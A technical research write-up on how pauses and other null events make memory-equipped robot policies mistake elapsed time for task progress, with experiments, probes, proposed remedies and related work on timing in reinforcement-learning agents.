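The main policy in the study is π0.5 with an added memory of 32 evenly sampled, time-stamped frames. Zhang and An interrupted its runs with null events, which take time but change nothing the task depends on. In these events, the robot held still, rolled its wrist back and forth, or closed its gripper on the air above the cube and returned.

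Each event had two conditions. In the visible condition, the memory stored the event's frames as usual. In the hidden condition, the robot went through the same event, but the memory stored none of the frames and the time stamps did not advance. The table shows successes out of 50 episodes.

| Event | PickXtimes, visible | PickXtimes, hidden | SwingXtimes, visible | SwingXtimes, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
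| None | 47 | n/a | 44 | n/a |
| Two pauses of 0.5 seconds | 43 | n/a | 45 | n/a |
| Two pauses of 1.5 seconds | 24 | n/a | 21 | n/a |
| Two pauses of 5 seconds | 16 | 45 | 10 | 47 |
| Two pauses of 15 seconds | 16 | 44 | 12 | 46 |
| Two wrist movements of 5 seconds | 16 | 46 | 10 | 45 |
| Grasps at the air | n/a | n/a | 23 | 47 |
| Many short stops at random times | 20 | 46 | 17 | 45 |

With two 5-second pauses, all 34 failures on PickXtimes and 36 of the 40 on SwingXtimes were early stops, in which the policy pressed the button before finishing the required repetitions. Zhang and An call this error phantom progress. Hiding the pauses restored success, so the physical interruption was not the cause. These effects are far larger than the variation between two runs of the same condition, which can differ in as many as 8 of 50 episodes.

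All 16 PickXtimes episodes with one repetition (K = 1) succeeded despite the pauses, because the first natural moment to press the button was also the right one. None of the 34 episodes with more repetitions succeeded. With a single pause at step 300, 25 of the 26 episodes with one or two repetitions succeeded, as they were nearly over by then, but only 1 of the 24 longer episodes did. The pause therefore makes the policy stop too soon at a later decision, rather than press the button immediately.

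### Changing only the time stamps

If the policy infers progress from its time stamps, changing them should change when it stops, even without a pause. Zhang and An multiplied every stamp by 1.5 without changing the frames. On PickXtimes, success fell from 47 to 18, and all 32 failures were early presses. Halving the stamps reduced success to 24, and most of the failures were extra repetitions. On SwingXtimes, halving the stamps had a similar effect, but multiplying them by 1.5 reduced success from 44 to 37, which could be due to chance.

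Halved stamps stay within the range the policy saw in training, so unfamiliar values can't explain this. In another test, the researchers fixed the stamps to those of a training episode that lasted 150 steps, or about one repetition. The policy succeeded in all 16 episodes with K = 1 and kept going too long in all 24 with K of at least 3. When the stamps came from a 600-step episode, or about four repetitions, it stopped too early in all 18 episodes with K of 3 or 4.

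Long pauses show that the policy does not just count each pause as a repetition. In PickXtimes runs without pauses, it typically pressed the button at about step 279 for one repetition and step 852 for five. Two 15-second pauses add 600 steps, so one repetition would end at about step 879, late enough for any K. A policy that relies on elapsed time should stop after at most one repetition, while one that counts the pauses together as a repetition should stop one short of K. Across both tasks, a retrained copy of the policy made 36 early presses in episodes with K of at least 3, and 34 of them came after at most one repetition. On fresh episodes, all 29 early presses did.

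A policy may pass a memory test without remembering what it was supposed to. In an exploratory experiment with a similar policy, a light blinked K times and the robot had to press a button K times. The signal lasted longer when there were more blinks. The policy succeeded in 24 of 50 episodes, and in 23 when the researchers hid the light but kept the signal's length. When every signal lasted 50 steps, it succeeded in only 6. Zhang and An treat this as weak evidence because the policy never reached the 60% success rate they had required in advance.

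### Frames that fill the memory

Removing the time stamps may not stop a policy from mistaking elapsed time for progress. Zhang and An trained one copy of the policy with stamps and one without. The copy without stamps completed 42 episodes of PickXtimes and 47 of SwingXtimes, about as many as the copy with them, and multiplying the stamps by 1.5 had no effect on it. But two 5-second pauses still cut its successes to 21 and 14, and hiding the pauses restored them to 44 and 46.

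The remaining damage came from the stored frames. Two 5-second pauses add 200 steps to 300 steps of work, so about 12 of the 32 evenly sampled frames come from the pauses. Zhang and An put blocks of identical frames in the memory without pausing the robot. Two frames did no harm, but twelve cut successes to 24 and 23. Filling the same number of slots with repeated frames of the robot at work did not significantly reduce success, so the harm does not come from having fewer distinct frames. It is still unclear which feature of the idle frames the policy responds to.

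The researchers also trained linear probes on the encoded memory frames, which the policy reads before choosing an action. On new PickXtimes demonstrations, a probe for the copy with stamps predicted the number of finished repetitions with an R² of 0.96. When the researchers inserted two pauses, its prediction rose by 1.38 repetitions, although the robot had done no more work. For the copy without stamps, R² was 0.93 and the prediction rose by 0.94. On SwingXtimes, the prediction for the copy without stamps rose by only 0.53, and the related shift in estimated time missed a threshold the researchers had set beforehand, so they draw no conclusion about pauses from that copy's probes.

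The probe for the copy with stamps learned from demonstrations in which time predicted progress, so it could use the same shortcut as the policy. The memory might still contain a better record of the repetitions, which the probe ignored. Training the probe on demonstrations with pauses would help show whether the memory contains such a record.

### Memories that resist null events

If the failures come from filling memory according to elapsed time, policies that select memory contents differently should fail differently. Zhang and An tested several existing policies on PickXtimes, with pauses of 15 seconds for the RoboMME policies and 5 seconds for SimpleMemVLA and LTM-π, which other groups developed separately. The table gives successes out of 50.

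| Policy | What enters memory | No event | Two pauses | Two wrist movements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main policy | Frames sampled evenly in time | 47 | 16 | 16 |
| TokenDrop | Parts of images that change | 39 | 30 | 21 |
| Keyframes | Images chosen at subgoals | 38 | 39 | 38 |
| Text subgoals | A written list of subgoals | 46 | 48 | 47 |
| SimpleMemVLA | Two frames per second | 50 | 47 | 38 |
| LTM-π | One entry per step | 50 | 7 | 15 |
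| π0.5 | Nothing | 18 | 19 | 20 |

TokenDrop is largely unaffected when the robot stays still, but not when its wrist rolls, because rolling changes the image at every step. Neither event had much effect on the two memories organised by subgoals. π0.5 without memory also seems unaffected, but it could hardly count even without these events, completing only 2 of the 34 episodes with more than one repetition.

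Organising memory by subgoals has drawbacks. The policy with a written list completed 1 of 50 SwingXtimes episodes, even without an event. When the robot grasped at air and did not return to its starting position, the keyframe policy's successes on PickXtimes fell from 38 to 27. Hiding the failed grasps prevented this drop.

The separately developed policies fit the explanation less well. LTM-π records the change between consecutive frames, which is close to zero during a pause, so Zhang and An expected pauses to harm it little, but they harmed it even more than wrist movements did. Pauses did little harm to SimpleMemVLA on PickXtimes, but on SwingXtimes its successes fell from 48 with hidden pauses to 36 with visible ones.

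### Training with pauses or indexing by events

One remedy is to add pauses to the training data. Zhang and An inserted one to three pauses into 80% of training samples, then tried a weaker version with fewer and shorter pauses. The other is an event index, which changes what enters the memory. It collapses a stretch of the episode to one frame if the robot returns to an earlier position, the scene is unchanged and no contact began or ended in between. It also drops most frames where the robot stands still, and renumbers the rest so that the time stamps count only the frames it keeps.

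The researchers used a second computer to train the policies with artificial pauses, so they trained an ordinary copy there too. The table gives successes out of 50, and the last two columns are for tests with two 5-second pauses.

| Policy | PickXtimes, no event | SwingXtimes, no event | PickXtimes, pauses | SwingXtimes, pauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary copy, first computer | 41 | 48 | 17 | 10 |
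| Same copy with event index | 36 | 48 | 34 | 30 |
| Ordinary copy, second computer | 32 | 46 | 16 | 11 |
| Trained with pauses | 24 | 19 | 25 | 10 |
| Trained with weaker pauses | 39 | 48 | 19 | 12 |

On PickXtimes, pauses no longer hurt the policy trained with them, but it had become worse at the task. On fresh episodes without pauses, it completed 7 of the 40 that required more than one repetition, while the ordinary copy completed 35. Zhang and An suggested, only after seeing the result, that the policy may have relied on time to count and had no replacement once time became unreliable. The weaker version counted better but gained little protection against pauses.

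Without retraining, the event index raised successes with wrist movements from 16 to 33 on PickXtimes, and successes with air-grasps from 13 to 43 on SwingXtimes. On fresh episodes with pauses, it raised successes from 10 to 36 on PickXtimes and from 14 to 32 on SwingXtimes.

But a real repetition can also return the robot and the scene to an earlier state, as when the robot releases the cube and comes back down to pick it up again. When Zhang and An applied the index to PickXtimes demonstrations, 116 of the 191 loops it collapsed spanned a change of subgoal. With the index and no null events, the main policy succeeded in 120 of 150 runs on fresh episodes, down from 139, and it sometimes made an extra repetition, which it never did otherwise. On the 15 other RoboMME tasks, the index made almost no difference overall.

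Short random stops were another weakness. They had cut the main policy's successes to 20 and 17, and the index raised them only to 27 and 24, a gain that could be chance. The index keeps the first five frames of every stop, so many brief stops still fill much of the memory. The index supports the explanation of the failure, but it is not ready for real robots because it relies on the simulator to locate the robot in the image and measure the force on its arm.

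### Keeping time without a time stamp

An agent can also keep time without receiving the time step or storing past frames. In *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents*, Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues (2019) trained simulated agents to reproduce an interval. The agent watched a screen on which two cues flashed between 0.17 and 1.67 seconds apart. After the second cue, it had to wait the same amount of time before moving its gaze to a target.

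An agent with an LSTM did this almost perfectly, including for intervals it had not trained on. Its main pattern of activity worked like a counter, rising between the cues and then falling back to its starting level over the same amount of time. An LSTM with fixed random weights did equally well when the rest of the agent was trained around it, so a recurrent network can supply a usable clock without learning one. This is another reason to compare a progress probe with one on an untrained network.

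An agent with no memory also learned the task, though less accurately. After the first cue, its gaze moved along a fixed path, and at the second cue it turned onto another path that led to the target. The position of its gaze indicated how much time had passed. A navigation agent could similarly measure time by taking a detour of a certain length. Holding the agent still would then interrupt its timing, whereas a counter in an LSTM could keep running.

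A recurrent agent can keep time with a signal that oscillates instead of rising steadily. In *Emergent time-keeping mechanisms in a deep reinforcement learning agent* (Pednekar, Garrido and colleagues, 2025), an agent had to choose a particular action on every fourth frame of a video. Its hidden state developed a strong oscillation with a period of four steps, and the agent still performed the task when the video was blank. Because the oscillation restarts with every cycle, it could be mistaken for progress within a repeated subtask.

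Agents can develop an internal clock even when they could get the same reward without one. In *Chronocooked*, Pednekar, Garrido-Pérez and colleagues (2026) trained agents in a small gridworld to put an onion in an oven, wait for a hidden timer and deliver the soup. Checking the oven carried no penalty, and the agent without memory mostly began checking at once. Recurrent agents with enough memory waited longer before checking continuously, and their wait increased with the cooking time. The researchers take the agents' varied movements during the wait as a sign of an internal clock, since an agent that timed itself by its movements would tend to repeat the same sequence.

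### When time belongs in the state

Sometimes an agent should track elapsed time. *Deep reinforcement learning with time-scale invariant memory* (2024) describes a T-shaped maze in which the agent must go to one of two goals depending on whether an earlier wait was long or short. Time also matters whenever an episode has a fixed limit, as Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) explain in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*.

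In one of their examples, an agent can stay in a safe state for no reward or jump to a trap. Jumping earns 1 point, and every later step in the trap costs 1. With n steps left, jumping therefore earns

1 − (n − 1) = 2 − n

The agent should wait until the last step and then jump for 1 point. An agent that doesn't know the remaining time can't learn this, because the safe state looks the same at every step.

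In another example, a driver is stuck in a queue. Waiting moves the car forward with a probability of 50%. Overtaking does so with a probability of 80% but causes a crash 10% of the time. If the car is one place from the exit with one step left, overtaking is better. With two steps left, waiting first and overtaking only if necessary succeeds with a probability of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 90%, compared with 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 88% for overtaking immediately. The right action therefore depends on the time left as well as the car's position.

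Pardo and colleagues conclude that the agent's input should include the remaining time, T − t, or a way to infer it. If the limit is fixed, elapsed time is enough, and an agent with memory can count it. In the corridor task with a limit of 20 steps, an agent at cell 5 that has not touched the switch needs 15 more steps. It can still succeed with 15 steps left but not with 14, even though its progress is the same. Its critic needs information about time to predict this difference, so finding elapsed time in an agent's activations does not mean that the agent mistakes it for progress.

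Many researchers use a time limit only to give the agent more varied practice. In that case, Pardo and colleagues recommend adding the estimated value of the last state when time runs out, instead of treating the timeout as the end of the task. This removes one reason for a critic to track the time limit. A simulated one-legged robot trained with this method in 200-step episodes learned to hop for at least a million steps.

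When a task depends on elapsed time, hiding a pause from a policy's memory should make it perform worse. Zhang and An trained a policy to move an object while a timer was in a certain window. It succeeded in all 50 episodes without a pause and in 35 after a visible pause. After a hidden pause, it acted too late and never succeeded. An event index would cause the same error.

### A pause test for navigators

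The following version of the test for a navigator is only a proposal. It uses the earlier agent, which must walk three laps before it leaves through a door. The ring has 20 cells, so the task takes 60 steps. Halfway through the first lap, the experimenter holds the agent still for 20 steps. In a second run, the experimenter instead makes it walk back and forth for 20 steps, ending where it started without passing the door. A third run repeats the hold but freezes the agent's hidden state and any step counter it receives. The table shows when the agent should leave.

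| What the agent relies on | Held still | Walked back and forth | Held still, memory frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | After 2 laps | After 2 laps | After 3 laps |
| Number of moves | After 3 laps | After 2 laps | After 3 laps |
| Record of laps | After 3 laps | After 3 laps | After 3 laps |

The walk back and forth should also disrupt an agent that encodes elapsed time in its position. All runs should fit well within the training time limit, or the agent may have good reason to change its behaviour after a delay.

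A pause can also improve a recurrent agent's performance, as it did for the Sokoban agent, and repeated identical images may produce an unfamiliar hidden state. Leaving exactly one lap early is therefore better evidence that the agent is tracking elapsed time than a general drop in success.

To test a route follower that stores past images, the experimenter could hold the robot still after the first landmark and store the images from the pause in some trials but not in others. If the agent skips the next part of the instruction only when those images are stored, it may be counting the pause as progress, much as NaVIDA may count off-route images. But the skip might also occur because the new images pushed the image of the first landmark out of memory.

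Zhang and An found this problem in RouteStick, where the robot must follow a route shown in a video at the start. Pauses cut successes from 33 to 7 out of 50 because frames from the pauses took memory slots from the video. Reserving those slots for the video raised successes to 32, even though the pauses remained visible. The same control would work for a route follower, with slots reserved for images from before the pause.
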